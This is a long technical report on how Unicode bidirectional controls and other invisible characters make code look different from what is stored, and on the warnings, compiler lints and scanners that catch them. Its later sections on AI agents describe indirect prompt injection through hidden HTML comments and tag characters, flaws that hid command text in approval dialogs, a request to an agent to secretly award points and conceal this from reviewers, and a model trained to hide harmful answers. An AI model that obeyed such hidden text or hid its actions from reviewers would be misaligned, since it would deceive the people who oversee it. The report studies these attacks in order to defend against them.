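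By default, the November 2021 highlighting excluded documents in Markdown, a simple format that programmers use for instructions and project descriptions. If it still does, a reviewer who follows GitHub's advice and opens a suspicious Markdown file in Visual Studio Code may see no highlight on a zero-width space. The release notes list no such exception for bidi controls, which have their own setting.

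According to GitHub's May 2025 announcement, Visual Studio Code still highlighted hidden characters by default. The editor's *Default settings reference* does not list the current defaults but gives a command that displays them in the user's own copy. Extensions can change the highlighting default for particular languages. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Marc Huisinga explained that the extension for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, turns the highlighting off in Lean files.

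Emacs, an older, highly customisable editor, still reorders text by default. According to GNU Emacs' *Bidirectional Display*, it makes paragraphs in source code run from left to right, but a control can still rearrange part of a line. GNU Emacs' *Bidirectional Editing* explains that the controls look like thin spaces unless the user turns on a mode that shows each one as an abbreviation in a small box.

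Boucher and Anderson write that Emacs now highlights suspected malicious uses of bidirectional controls. Users have to run a command to see the highlighting, and a reviewer who suspects nothing has no reason to run it. GNU Emacs (2021) introduced the command for version 29.1, and GNU Emacs' *Function: highlight-confusing-reorderings* still describes it as a command that checks either the selected text or the whole file.

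The next table compares how the tools treat bidi controls. The entries for Vim and JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA come from the October 2021 test and may be out of date. The last column has a dash for editors because they do not control merging.

| Tool | What the reviewer sees | On by default? | Where it applies | Can it block a merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Banner, and a button to switch between the two orders | Yes | Files; also pull requests in Müller's test | Not stated |
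| GitLab | One special character, with the code still in the misleading order | Yes | Merge requests and whole files | Not stated |
| Bitbucket | Highlighted code point, with the code in stored order | Yes | Pull requests and other displays of code | Not stated |
| Visual Studio Code | Visible controls; effect on the order not stated | Yes, according to the 2021 release notes | Open file; diffs not stated | – |
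| Emacs | Reordered text with controls as thin spaces; a command highlights suspicious passages | Reordering yes, highlighting no | Selected text or whole file | – |
| Vim (2021) | Code point on macOS and Ubuntu, mangled line on Windows | Yes | Open file; diffs not stated | – |
| IntelliJ IDEA (2021) | Visible control character | Not stated | Open file; diffs not stated | – |

### Every control, or only the suspicious ones?

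Emacs highlights so little by default partly because its maintainer, Eli Zaretskii, objected to marking every control. Corbet's article describes the argument on the Emacs developers' mailing list in November 2021. Several contributors had proposed ways to make all the controls stand out, and Zaretskii replied that this would add "visual noise" to legitimate text and teach people to ignore the warnings. His example was the Hebrew translation of the Emacs tutorial, which uses overrides to display command names correctly. GitHub was already marking the lines that contained these overrides, although they were harmless.

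Zaretskii wanted the editor to examine what a control does to the text around it. For example, he considered it highly suspicious for a control to force a Latin letter to run from right to left, because almost no legitimate text needs this. The new command uses this kind of test. It flagged two overrides that the tutorial's translators had used incorrectly, but not the legitimate ones.

Gregory Heytings, another contributor, preferred getting too many false alarms to missing a single attack. He found a deceptive example that the command did not catch, and argued that no test of this kind could be complete. Zaretskii corrected the command to catch that example and pointed out that users who did not mind false alarms could already highlight every control. Corbet sided with Zaretskii, arguing that people eventually stop noticing warnings that are usually wrong.

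One reader of the article argued that false alarms are a security risk because users turn the warning off or stop paying attention to it. Another replied that catching only one of two tricks may achieve nothing, since attackers will switch to the other. A third said the right balance depends on the project, because many projects never contain a right-to-left character.

The 2021 search of Rust packages supports the third reader. It found so few controls that marking every one would rarely distract most programmers. The marks would mainly distract people who write in Hebrew, Arabic and other right-to-left scripts, and for them a test like Zaretskii's is more useful. Their projects could still run a stricter check on code from strangers.

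A tool raises more false alarms when it also marks other characters. On the Atlassian Community forum, a Bitbucket user complained about a warning on a non-breaking space, which the user believed Bitbucket had inserted while formatting a footnote. Non-breaking spaces are ordinary in formatted text, and Lean programmers routinely use mathematical symbols. Giving these characters the same warning as an override makes the rare dangerous character harder to spot.

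### Do reviewers notice?

Corbet and Müller, like Boucher and Anderson, examined what software displays and did not measure whether reviewers notice the signs or act on them. A warning is useful only if reviewers notice it, understand it and then inspect the code, and the published tests establish only that the warning appears.

Odd colours are one possible clue in an editor without warnings. Corbet thought the colours in an Emacs example made the trick reasonably clear, because a line that looked like active code had the colour of a comment. Müller pointed out a wrongly coloured command in a Python example. But both knew the code was deceptive, and Müller was showing readers where to look.

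Syntax highlighting looks wrong only for some attacks and in some editors. Boucher and Anderson warn that an attacker who knew which editor an organisation used could therefore try several versions in it and choose the one that looked most normal. A reviewer who spots one published example may still miss an attack designed for the editor they use.

A jumping cursor is an even weaker clue. The GNU Emacs manual describes both cursor jumps and selections that split into separate pieces as normal for bidirectional text. A programmer who works with Hebrew would have no reason to find either effect suspicious, though one who only reads English code might. A reviewer who scrolls through a diff without moving the cursor or selecting text would never see them.

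The only evidence about how people respond to the marks is indirect and anecdotal. Bitbucket users noticed the marks in their own documents, and one asked in March 2023 how to disable them. A Lean user described the highlighting in Visual Studio Code as harmful to working with the language. These people saw the warnings and wanted them gone, but they were looking at harmless text that they knew well. We cannot tell from their complaints how they would have reacted to a mark in a stranger's code, though reviewers who turn the marks off will not see them there either.

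## Which compilers and automatic checks catch these characters, and at what cost?

An automatic check works on the stored text, so it can find a bidi control as easily as the letter a, without relying on a reviewer to notice a mark on the screen. Deciding which controls to reject is harder, because some belong in the file. By default, Rust's compiler rejects nine of the twelve, while GCC warns only about those without a closing character. Java's developers left the matter to code editors.

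### A full ban or a closing rule

Boucher and Anderson say the simplest defence is for languages and their compilers to ban raw bidi controls anywhere in source code. Programs could still print Hebrew and Arabic correctly, because programmers can write a control as an escape sequence, a short run of visible characters that stands for another character. In Rust, `\u{2067}` stands for a right-to-left isolate. The escape sequence doesn't reorder the line in the source file. The compiler replaces it with the real control, which takes effect when the finished program displays its text.

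Escape sequences don't help in comments. The compiler skips comments, so an escape sequence there never becomes a control. The reader sees a code number in the middle of a sentence that is still in the wrong order. A ban therefore causes few problems in strings but can make comments hard to read. Davis and colleagues give the example of a Hebrew comment that cites a section of the Unicode rules. The comment's parts appear in the wrong order until the writer wraps it in a right-to-left embedding or isolate. Under a ban, the writer would have to reword the comment or split it up.

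Boucher and Anderson prefer a rule that allows controls in comments and strings if each one has its closing character before the comment or string ends. An unterminated control can move the closing quotation mark and the code after it, but a control that ends before the quotation mark affects neither. The Hebrew comment passes if its writer includes the closing character.

The closing rule prevents isolates from distorting code outside comments and strings, but it doesn't always prevent embeddings and overrides from doing so. The algorithm can attach a number to right-to-left text even after the embedding around that text has ended, as the Unicode annex shows with a book title and its price. Boucher and Anderson's claim that the rule makes such distortion impossible is therefore too strong. The rule also permits reordering inside a string, so a file path or web address there may still look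 different from the stored one.

As a compromise, Davis and colleagues suggest that a checking tool ban the controls everywhere except in comments that run to the end of the line. No code follows such a comment on the same line, so the reordering stays inside the comment. Hebrew and Arabic writers could then keep their comments readable, and the tool would not have to check that each control has its closing character.

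None of these rules catches text that appears in a misleading order without the banned controls. In one of Davis and colleagues' examples, a string containing a number and a string containing Hebrew letters swap places on the screen. Other examples use only directional marks and contain no Hebrew or Arabic letters, so they would not look foreign in an English-language project.

A compiler could instead run the bidirectional algorithm on each line and check whether the names, strings and operators are displayed in the order they are stored. Davis and colleagues consider this fairly easy with existing Unicode software, though they expect detecting a string that seems to end in the wrong place to be harder. Because the test would depend on what the reader sees, the compiler could accept a Hebrew comment with harmless controls and still reject a line that displays two strings in swapped positions.

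### What the compilers do now

Rust has the strictest default of the major compilers covered here. Its developers released version 1.56.1 on the day of the disclosure, according to the timeline published by Openwall (2021). This version added two lints, automatic checks for suspicious code. One covers comments and the other literals, meaning strings and single characters written into the code. Rust's *Deny-by-default Lints* lists both at the level "deny", so a control stops compilation with an error. The message identifies the control and suggests removing it or, in a literal, escaping it.

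The Rust lints apply to the nine embedding, override, isolate and closing characters, but not to the three directional marks, so Hebrew and Arabic programmers can use these marks to repair a scrambled line. Davis and colleagues show a line of Rust that becomes readable once its writer adds a left-to-right mark after each name. However, the lints also miss deceptive lines that rely on the marks.

A project can turn the lints off, but only with a visible instruction. Cargo, the tool that downloads and builds Rust packages, also normally silences lints in downloaded packages so that a new lint does not break other people's builds. A bidirectional control in a downloaded package therefore does not stop the build of a project that uses the package.

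In May 2026, the developers of Rust's Cargo added the same pair of lints for manifests, the configuration files that list a package's name, version and dependencies. They had considered making Cargo escape the controls in strings automatically, but decided people might have legitimate reasons to leave them unescaped. With separate lints, a project can allow controls in strings and still reject them in comments. When someone publishes a package, Cargo removes the manifest's comments but leaves any controls in its strings.

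Rust's *Lints* lists "deny" as the default for both manifest checks. Cargo's linting system reached ordinary users in Rust 1.100.0 on 12 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026). The code in Rust's *text_direction_codepoint_in_comment.rs* reports any of the nine controls in a manifest comment, even if the control has a closing character. The settings for these lints are in the manifest itself, so one change could add a control and turn off the check for it, and the reviewer would have to notice the changed setting.

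GCC uses the closing rule. *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters* (Polacek, 2021) added the option `-Wbidi-chars`, which has three levels. The default, "unpaired", warns about controls that lack a proper closing character, "any" warns about every control, and "none" turns the warning off. The check covers comments, strings, single characters and names in C and C++. Polacek had not tested it with Fortran, and another developer, Jakub Jelinek, pointed out that the problem also affects other languages GCC can compile, such as Go and D.

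A GCC warning does not stop the build unless the project treats warnings as errors, so someone has to read the build log to notice it. At first, GCC printed the suspicious line with its raw controls, and a terminal could reorder the line inside the warning. David Malcolm, another GCC developer, fixed this on the day the check was added. The warning now shows the controls as code points, and a further change labels each one with its name and marks where its effect ends.

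GCC's check initially treated escape sequences like raw controls. This caused false alarms in LibreOffice, an office suite that builds some of its strings in pieces, so the opening control might be in one piece and the rest of the text in another. In the patch message archived by Sourceware, Polacek called these warnings overzealous because no editor known to the developers turns an escape sequence into the control it stands for. Under the documentation proposed by Polacek (2022), GCC ignores escapes unless the programmer adds "ucn" (short for "universal character name", the C term for such an escape) to the option.

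Escapes can still cause problems later. In the GCC discussion *-Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs* (2022), Jelinek warned that names containing unpaired escapes could look strange in the tools that link and inspect compiled programs. Polacek kept the optional check partly for this reason and partly because an escape in a program that generates code can become a raw control in the generated code, which then needs its own check.

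Clang, the other main compiler for C and C++, has no such warning. Boucher and Anderson report that the LLVM project, which develops Clang, left it out because of its effect on performance. The project put the check in clang-tidy, a separate linter (a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it). serge-sans-paille submitted the patch, *Misleading bidirectional detection* (2021), on the day of the disclosure, and it covers comments and strings. LLVM's *MisleadingBidirectionalCheck.h* still describes a warning about unterminated controls. A C file that triggers a warning in GCC can therefore go unflagged in a project that uses Clang, unless the project also runs clang-tidy with this check enabled.

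Clang-tidy also has a check for names that contain right-to-left letters, since these names can change how a whole line appears. LLVM's *MisleadingIdentifierCheck.h* describes the check as finding all such names, so it catches some cases that a search for controls misses. However, a team that names its variables in Hebrew would get warnings throughout its code.

| Tool | What triggers the check | Where it applies | Default result |
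|---|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Any of nine controls | Comments and literals | Error |
| Cargo | Any of the same nine controls | Comments and literals in manifests | Error |
| GCC, from version 12 | Controls without a proper closing character | Comments, literals and names in C and C++ | Warning |
| clang-tidy | Controls without a closing character | Comments and strings in C and C++ | Warning if the project runs the check |
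| Java compiler | No check announced in response to the disclosure | – | – |

### Separate linters and scanners

Programmers in Python, JavaScript and Go can use separate tools to check for these characters. Pylint, a general linter for Python, has a check called `bidirectional-unicode`, and the security scanner Bandit has one called `trojansource`. JavaScript programmers can run `anti-trojan-source` by itself or as an extension to the linter ESLint. For Go, the linter collection golangci-lint includes `bidichk`, which is close to what Go's maintainers wanted in 2017.

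Dart, a language for building apps, comes with an analyser. Dart's *text_direction_code_point_in_comment* describes a check for controls in both comments and strings. The check is stricter than GCC's default because it flags the example string even though that string has a closing character. The recommended fix for intentional controls is again to escape them.

Some commercial scanners cover several programming languages. For example, the rule in CodeAnt AI's *Text* classes the use of bidi characters as "security-sensitive". That label gives a reviewer a reason to look, but it could apply to a harmless Hebrew comment as easily as to an attack.

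These tools only work if a project installs them and keeps the relevant checks on, so they are least likely to protect a small project whose maintainers have never heard of Trojan Source.

### Whose job is it?

The Rust Security Response WG wrote that the issue was not a flaw in the compiler, and Polacek wrote the same about GCC. Both projects still added a check. They agreed with Java's developers that the compiler translates the code correctly, but did not think this settled who should protect programmers.

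People who want to keep the check out of compilers argue that it isn't a compiler's job to protect developers from every possible vulnerability. Linters already look for unconventional code, and leaving this check to them keeps compilers fast. A linter can also be stricter than a compiler, since a project with no right-to-left text can ban every control without affecting anyone else.

Boucher and Anderson reply that compilers already warn about some dangerous code that the language allows. Most C compilers, for example, warn by default about `gets`, an unsafe function for reading input. A compiler warning reaches everyone who builds the program, including people who don't use a linter. They also want the protection on by default, with a specific option required to turn it off. GCC's and Rust's developers evidently found the slowdown acceptable, though the concern about speed is reasonable.

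The argument for fixing this in editors is that the deception happens only when software displays the code. The bidirectional algorithm lets applications adjust that display, so an editor can divide a line into names, strings and operators and show them in their stored order. Davis and colleagues report that Microsoft's Visual Studio does this. The approach also fixes lines that are misleading without any bidirectional controls, and Hebrew and Arabic writers lose nothing.

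But people also read code on websites, in terminals and in emails, and an attacker needs only one reviewer whose software shows the misleading version. Even the same product can behave differently across operating systems, since Visual Studio on macOS displayed the misleading code in the 2021 test. Better editors would most help people who work with right-to-left text, but a project cannot make every contributor and reviewer use one.

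Boucher and Anderson consider the problem, strictly speaking, one for the language to solve. A rule in the language's specification would apply to every compiler, so the same C file would not pass one and fail another. By the time of their 2023 paper, none of the languages they tested had changed its specification, so they counted all of them as still formally vulnerable, even where a compiler had a defence.

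A new specification would not repair compilers already in use. Debian's security tracker still listed the Rust 1.48 compiler in an older release as vulnerable, although it rated the issue "unimportant". Specifications can still help by permitting left-to-right marks between parts of the code, as Davis and colleagues recommend, so that programmers can correct the display without changing what the program does.

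Davis and colleagues want protections in linters, compilers and editors, because the same code may pass through several repositories, compilers and editors. Theirs is the most convincing answer, since each tool protects people the others miss. A project that can't wait for all of these tools to add protections should run its own check on every proposed change, which works regardless of the contributor's editor or the users' compiler.

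### Where to run a check

A check can run on the programmer's own computer before each commit. It gives the fastest feedback and is good at catching accidents, such as a control copied in with text from a website. It offers little protection against a malicious contributor, who can skip it.

A check on a pull request runs on a server the project controls, and the project can refuse to merge a change that fails. If the check examines only the added lines, an old Hebrew comment will not trigger it on every change. But it will also miss controls already in the project and any in packages the project downloads.

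Boucher and Anderson recommend scanning the source code before each build and stopping the build if the scan finds a control. This also finds controls in older code, and in downloaded packages if the scan includes their source. But by then a control may have been in the project for some time, and others may have copied the code. Some scripts also run directly from the repository without a build. Using both a pull-request check and a build check covers more than using either alone.

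How much work a check takes to write depends on the rule it enforces. A full ban needs only a search for certain code points, which works the same way in every programming language. A closing rule requires the tool to recognise where comments and strings end, and each language marks them differently. Davis and colleagues note that this is still quick to add, because the tool has to understand only those two parts of the language. A test for look-alike names must also recognise names.

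The closing rule also produces some false alarms, as the stray controls in the GitHub search showed. Boucher and Anderson expect makers of programming tools that insert these controls to start adding the closing characters. A project that adopts the rule may have to clean up its existing files first.

### Files that are not source code

Most of these checks cover only program code. The 2021 GitHub search also excluded files in markup languages, which people use for documents and web pages. But a configuration file can determine which packages a program downloads, and people copy commands from documentation into their terminals. AI coding agents also follow instructions in text files stored alongside the code. A hidden control in any of these files could mislead a reviewer without a compiler processing the file.

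Cargo's new lints close part of this gap for Rust manifests, but controls should not be banned from every file. Davis and colleagues warn that tools must not require escaping in plain text or Markdown, because such files need the controls to display text properly. In a plain text file, the reader would see the escape sequence itself. However, agent instruction files are often written in Markdown, so a check that exempts all Markdown would also exempt text that can direct an agent's actions.

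A project can base its rule for each file on the file's purpose. An English-language instruction file rarely needs a bidi control, so a full ban there would cause almost no problems. A Hebrew user guide needs a more permissive rule, such as requiring closing characters and reporting new controls to a reviewer. The project can list the files where it expects right-to-left text, as long as contributors cannot add files to that list without approval.

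Davis and colleagues propose that tools for source code require escapes for bidi controls, most other invisible formatting characters, misleading kinds of blank space, and code points that Unicode has not yet assigned. The list of unassigned code points needs regular updates, or the tool will reject new characters that people have started to use. They are more cautious about homoglyphs, because a tool that does not parse the code may flag ordinary Cyrillic letters in a Russian sentence, which they expect users to find unacceptable.

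## How does the problem carry over to AI outputs and agent-written code?

Stored order and display order can differ in the same way whether a person or a language model writes the text, but it is harder to find out how a control got into a model's text. In the Trojan Source threat model, a control in a suspicious place points to a contributor, whom the project can question. A model may have copied the control from a file, picked it up from text that an outsider planted, or generated it without either source, and the character is identical in all three cases.

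Advice for human programmers fits agent-written code poorly. The documentation for Pylint's *bidirectional-unicode / E2502* check tells programmers to remove bidirectional control characters if they did not write them or do not work in a right-to-left language. Someone supervising a coding agent wrote none of the code, so following this advice literally would mean removing every control, including the ones a Hebrew sentence needs.

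The amount of material to review is also growing quickly. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) counted 18.9 million new public issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests on GitHub in June 2026 and 29.4 million in September. The counts include work by people and AI agents, so they do not show how much of the code AI wrote.

### Where people read what an AI produced

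Code review is one of the places where a person checks a model's work. In each, the person reads the text as displayed, while a machine uses the stored characters.

| Place | What the person sees | What the machine acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Formatted text in display order | The stored characters, once someone pastes them into a program or the model rereads the conversation |
| Code change | A diff in display order, with or without warnings | The stored file, which a compiler or interpreter reads |
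| Approval prompt | The prompt's rendering of a command, sometimes incomplete | The stored command, which the computer runs |
| Log or transcript | A formatted view, or the raw file in an editor | The stored record, which search and monitoring tools read |

A chat answer takes effect only when someone uses it, for example by pasting a command into a terminal. Bidi controls usually survive copy and paste, so the pasted command can differ from the one the person checked on the screen. Links have a similar weakness because a link's visible label can differ from its address. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to show some links in the terminal as plain text, including those whose address contains a control character or starts with an invisible character. It is unclear from the changelog whether "control character" includes bidi controls.

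People often read an agent's code changes in the agent's own software before the code reaches GitHub or GitLab, so the warnings on those sites may come late or not at all. In August, several of Claude Code's diff views began using the raw contents stored by Git and ignoring project settings that could alter what the diff shows. This removes one possible difference between the screen and the file, but the software that displays the raw contents may still apply the bidirectional algorithm.

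Even a perfectly displayed diff shows only the finished code. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) points out that an agent may already have run commands, used the network or read files outside the project. Approval prompts are meant to let users stop such actions, but people seem to read them less carefully than code. The article cites a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The users reported their own habits, and the survey did not measure how many harmful actions they approved.

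Approval prompts also provide the clearest public example of invisible characters causing trouble in an AI tool. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic fixed on 6 August. Padding a command with tabs or invisible Unicode characters could hide part of it in the approval dialog, so a person could approve the command after seeing only some of it. The flaw concerned missing text, whereas a bidi control would show all the text in the wrong order. The release notes do not name the characters or mention anyone exploiting the flaw.

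Later changes to Claude Code dealt with related gaps. Since 18 August, its permission dialogs have not offered the "don't ask again" option when they cannot display the full contents. Since 30 October, users have been unable to approve a call from its list of recently blocked actions unless they can read the whole call, even if the only reason they can't is that the terminal window is too short.

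Approval can fail even when the text contains no unusual characters. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reported that the security company Wiz had found a way to bypass approval in six products using symlinks, which are file-system entries that point to other files. Making every character visible would not fix this flaw.

People use logs and transcripts to find out afterwards what an agent did. Claude Code saves its sessions as JSON Lines, a text format with one record per line. A person can read a formatted transcript or open the saved file, and a bidi control may appear differently in each. A search of the log may also miss a word if an invisible character splits it.

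The person and the model may not receive the same material. Since August, Claude Code's description of its command-line tool has always included a note that command output goes to the model but does not reliably reach the user. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) showed that terminal control codes can also remove text from the user's screen after the model has received it. The model sometimes receives less than the person, too. In November 2026, Anthropic began shortening commands over 1,000 characters in the notices Claude receives about background work, leaving only the start and end of each command.

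### Innocent copying

An agent working with multilingual text has good reasons to reproduce bidi controls. In *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text*, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, describes a tooltip containing a Persian document title that ends in "(FAQ)". Without controls, "(FAQ)" appears on the wrong side of the Persian words. Adding an isolate and its closing character corrects the order. An agent that translates or reorganises such a page has to preserve both characters, and a reviewer who deletes them will damage the text.

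A scan of public repositories suggests that most invisible characters have explanations of this kind. Nakibly and Babo searched the introductory README files of the two million most popular GitHub repositories for direction overrides, zero-width characters, variation selectors and tag characters, which are invisible copies of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Only 1,777 READMEs, or 0.09%, contained any of these. The researchers checked them all by hand and found that almost all were legitimate. Many of the characters belonged to emoji or to Persian and Arabic spelling, and some were left over from copying and pasting.

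The count combines overrides with the other characters, but it implies that fewer than one popular README in a thousand contained an override. It covers files that agents read, so it doesn't show how often agents copy the characters into their own work.

The same study shows how easily copied text can lead to a wrong accusation. Many projects have templates for new issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies the template's hidden notes into each new item. An automated classifier flagged 13,141 items that seemed to contain hidden text aimed at an AI. In 60% of them, all the hidden text came from the project's template, so the person who posted the item had not written it. A stray control in an agent's output may also have been copied, so a reviewer needs to check the agent's sources before drawing conclusions.

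### Text from an outsider

Coding agents read issues, web pages, documentation and the output of other tools, much of which outsiders can write. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security organisation, warns that anything an agent reads can contain hidden instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An outsider's text could therefore affect the output if the agent copies characters from it or follows an instruction in it.

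Some developers already guard against the copying of bidi controls. The security company Zscaler offers a server that gives AI agents access to its products. According to Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, the server removes the full range of bidi controls, along with zero-width and other invisible characters, from every result before an agent receives it. This precaution does not show that anyone has tried such an attack. The filtering may also remove controls that Hebrew or Arabic text needs.

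In at least one demonstration, a security researcher acting as an outsider made a model write invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how instructions in an email led Microsoft's assistant to put tag characters into a link that could carry the user's private information unseen. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) cites an August 2024 news report that Microsoft had dealt with the problem. The case involved tag characters rather than bidirectional controls, and it misled an ordinary user of the assistant.

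Nakibly and Babo found an attempt to make an agent deceive a reviewer, though it did not use invisible characters in the code. The owner of a small game program has a coding agent carry out requests from the program's users. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points, and told the agent to conceal this part during review and disguise the user's name in the code if necessary. The request was in ordinary English and would work only if the agent treated a user's wishes as the owner's instructions.

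### Characters from the model itself

There appear to be no publicly documented cases of a model using bidi controls to mislead a reviewer, or of a model inserting them into its output without a source text or an instruction that explains them. Models may well sometimes write the controls in Hebrew or Arabic text, where they can be correct, but no one seems to have published a count. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that misleading or unexplained use doesn't happen.

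The closest evidence concerns characters other than bidirectional controls, or other ways of hiding text, and in most of it someone deliberately caused the behaviour. *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) trained a model to answer harmful questions in invisible characters behind an innocent-looking reply. This shows that a model can be trained to hide text, but it is not evidence that ordinary training has the same effect.

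Agents also write hidden notes because their owners want them to. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden markers on GitHub that projects used to direct their own agents. The markers were HTML comments, which GitHub stores but does not display. In about 71% of them, agents were coordinating with each other, for example by claiming a task so that no other agent would start it. The markers became about five times as common between June and September 2026, relative to the number of new issues and pull requests.

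This practice is usually harmless, so hidden text from an agent is not by itself a sign of deception. But it also hides some decisions from the reviewer. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same markers, and the researchers did not test whether the projects' software checks who wrote them.

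In a July 2026 forum post, *Anyone else dealing with hidden Unicode characters in AI generated text?*, an unnamed user complained of invisible characters and odd spacing in text copied from ChatGPT and other models. This is the only one of these reports in which nobody had deliberately caused the characters. The user did not identify them, and they could have come from the chat page's formatting instead of the model. Someone would need to examine the model's raw output to find out which.

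### Text that models read and people cannot see

In a Trojan Source attack, the person sees every letter but in a misleading order, whereas hidden text aimed at AI readers is invisible to them. GitHub's 2025 warning addresses this second danger and mentions AI as a reader of hidden text.

Tag characters are the best-known Unicode method for hiding text. Because they correspond to ordinary letters, they can spell out a message that almost no font displays. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models read these characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that the coding agent Amp did the same until its maker fixed the problem.

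On GitHub, however, people who hide text for AI readers rarely use Unicode. Of the 107 popular repositories whose READMEs contained such text, 105 used HTML comments. Only one used invisible Unicode, to tell AI assistants to praise a particular contributor's work. Nakibly and Babo attribute the preference for HTML comments to convenience, since the comments need no special characters and so many projects use them legitimately that another one attracts no attention.

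The researchers also searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. In one, the maintainers of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, saw an ordinary bug report, but the AI agent that sorts the project's reports also received a hidden instruction to copy a secret access token to a place where it could leak. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any after the researchers removed the HTML comments.

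These numbers don't cover invisible Unicode in issues and pull requests, because the researchers searched those only for HTML comments. They argue, based on the READMEs, that this search missed little. That is plausible, but any stranger can open an issue, and strangers may choose different methods from the project owners who write READMEs.

Hidden text can undermine review even when it is well meant. About 11% of the 374 texts that steered what an AI wrote were plans or briefings that people had deliberately hidden from human readers. One, in a project for the data-analysis library pandas, was labeled "invisible to human reviewers" and set out how to split a large change into five. The human and AI reviewers of that change therefore worked from different descriptions of it.

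Tag characters have since spread beyond attacks on AI. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that phishers had put them inside words such as "funding" in emails about business loans. The recipient saw a normal word, but a filter searching the stored text for that word might miss it. Microsoft found the emails with a search it had built to detect hidden instructions for AI assistants. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, and heavy use of the characters continued until mid-May.

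The sampled emails contained no hidden instructions. The phishers used tag characters to try to make software misread text that people could still read, as spammers had done years earlier with right-to-left overrides. Microsoft says that protections such as sender and link checks caught more than 99% of the messages without needing to detect the tag characters.

### Why this evidence does not transfer to bidi controls

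An experiment in which a model obeys a sentence written in tag characters tests whether the model can decode the added message. Bidi controls rearrange existing text without adding a message to decode, so an experiment on them has to test whether the person and the model understand the same visible letters differently. That depends on the display software as much as on the model.

Researchers tend to leave bidi controls out of these experiments. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether models follow invisible instructions, but it encodes them only in zero-width and tag characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* excluded the right-to-left override, then removed the nine remaining bidirectional characters from its main experiments. Neither study can show how a model responds to a reordered line.

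Findings about detecting tag characters do not carry over to bidi controls either. Microsoft could treat tag characters as a strong warning sign because ordinary email almost never contains them. The main exceptions were the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which a rule can easily exclude. Bidi controls have too many legitimate uses in Hebrew, Arabic and Persian for a short list of exceptions, so the same rule would raise more false alarms for people who write in those languages.

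A filter for one group of hidden characters may ignore another. The sample code that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, published for cleaning text is meant to remove tag characters and keeps everything outside their range, including every bidi control. Zscaler's filter removes both tag characters and bidi controls. A product that advertises protection against "hidden Unicode" could work like either, so a buyer has to ask which characters it covers.

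### Is the risk serious?

One view is that bidi controls are now a poor way to deceive anyone. There are only twelve, their code points are public, and a simple search finds them all. They also have little reason to be in most English-language code. Microsoft makes the same point about tag characters, saying that a trick meant to make a message look harmless can make it easier to catch. The popular READMEs on GitHub offer limited support for this view. Almost all the text hidden in them for AI readers was in ordinary HTML comments rather than rare characters, but very little of it was an attack.

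The opposing view is that an easy search protects people only if someone runs it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* says that simple pattern filters in coding agents miss Trojan Source text, among other things. But a filter that lists the bidirectional controls will find them, as Pylint's does, so filters miss them only when developers leave them off the list. The paper also argues that people who build software by prompting a model can generate more code than they can review by hand.

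The Claude Code flaw supports this second view. Anthropic fixed it nearly five years after *Trojan Source* made invisible characters a familiar problem in source code. Code editors and review sites had added warnings by then, but the approval dialog, a newer place for people to read text, still lacked similar protection.

Both views can be right about different parts of the same project. If a project automatically rejects all bidi controls in pull requests, a deceptive one is unlikely to get through. But the project may not check its agents' chat answers, commands or transcripts for them. Commands are the most urgent of these to check, because the agent executes them before any check on the pull request runs.

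## Can an AI reviewer catch what a human reviewer misses?

An AI reviewer has a clear advantage over a person because it normally reads the same stored text as the compiler. If a security check looks active on the screen but is inside a comment, a language model receives it as part of the comment. Whether models use this advantage well is much less certain. The main experiments with reordered text measure how well a model recovers what a person sees, which is the wrong skill for reviewing code.

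### What reaches the model

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tokenizer's vocabulary depends mostly on how often strings occur in sample text. Common words get their own tokens, while rare strings are split into pieces. Some tokenizers also have a token for every possible byte, so they can represent any character. A right-to-left override takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, so it may reach the model as three tokens. Other tokenizers replace a character they don't know with a general "unknown" token, and the model then cannot tell an override from any other unfamiliar character.

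The code that models are trained on probably contains few bidi controls, since the 2021 search of Rust's library found almost none. The controls are more common in Hebrew and Arabic prose, where they are usually harmless, so a model has had few examples from which to learn what a suspicious one looks like.

An invisible character inside a word like "admin" also forces a tokenizer to use several tokens, even if it has a single token for the whole word. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers and tested them on about 5,000 questions in five languages, many with altered characters or spelling. All 14 performed poorly on unusual Unicode formatting, such as letters in circles. The models were small, and circled letters are not bidi controls, but the result suggests that no common tokenizer avoids the difficulty with rare characters.

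If software strips the bidirectional controls before the model reads the code, the model can still follow the program's real logic because the remaining characters stay in stored order. But it can no longer see the evidence that someone may have tried to mislead the human reviewers.

A model that works from a screenshot can make the same mistake as a human reviewer, because the screenshot shows the text in display order and doesn't contain the control characters.

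### Understanding the code and spotting the deception

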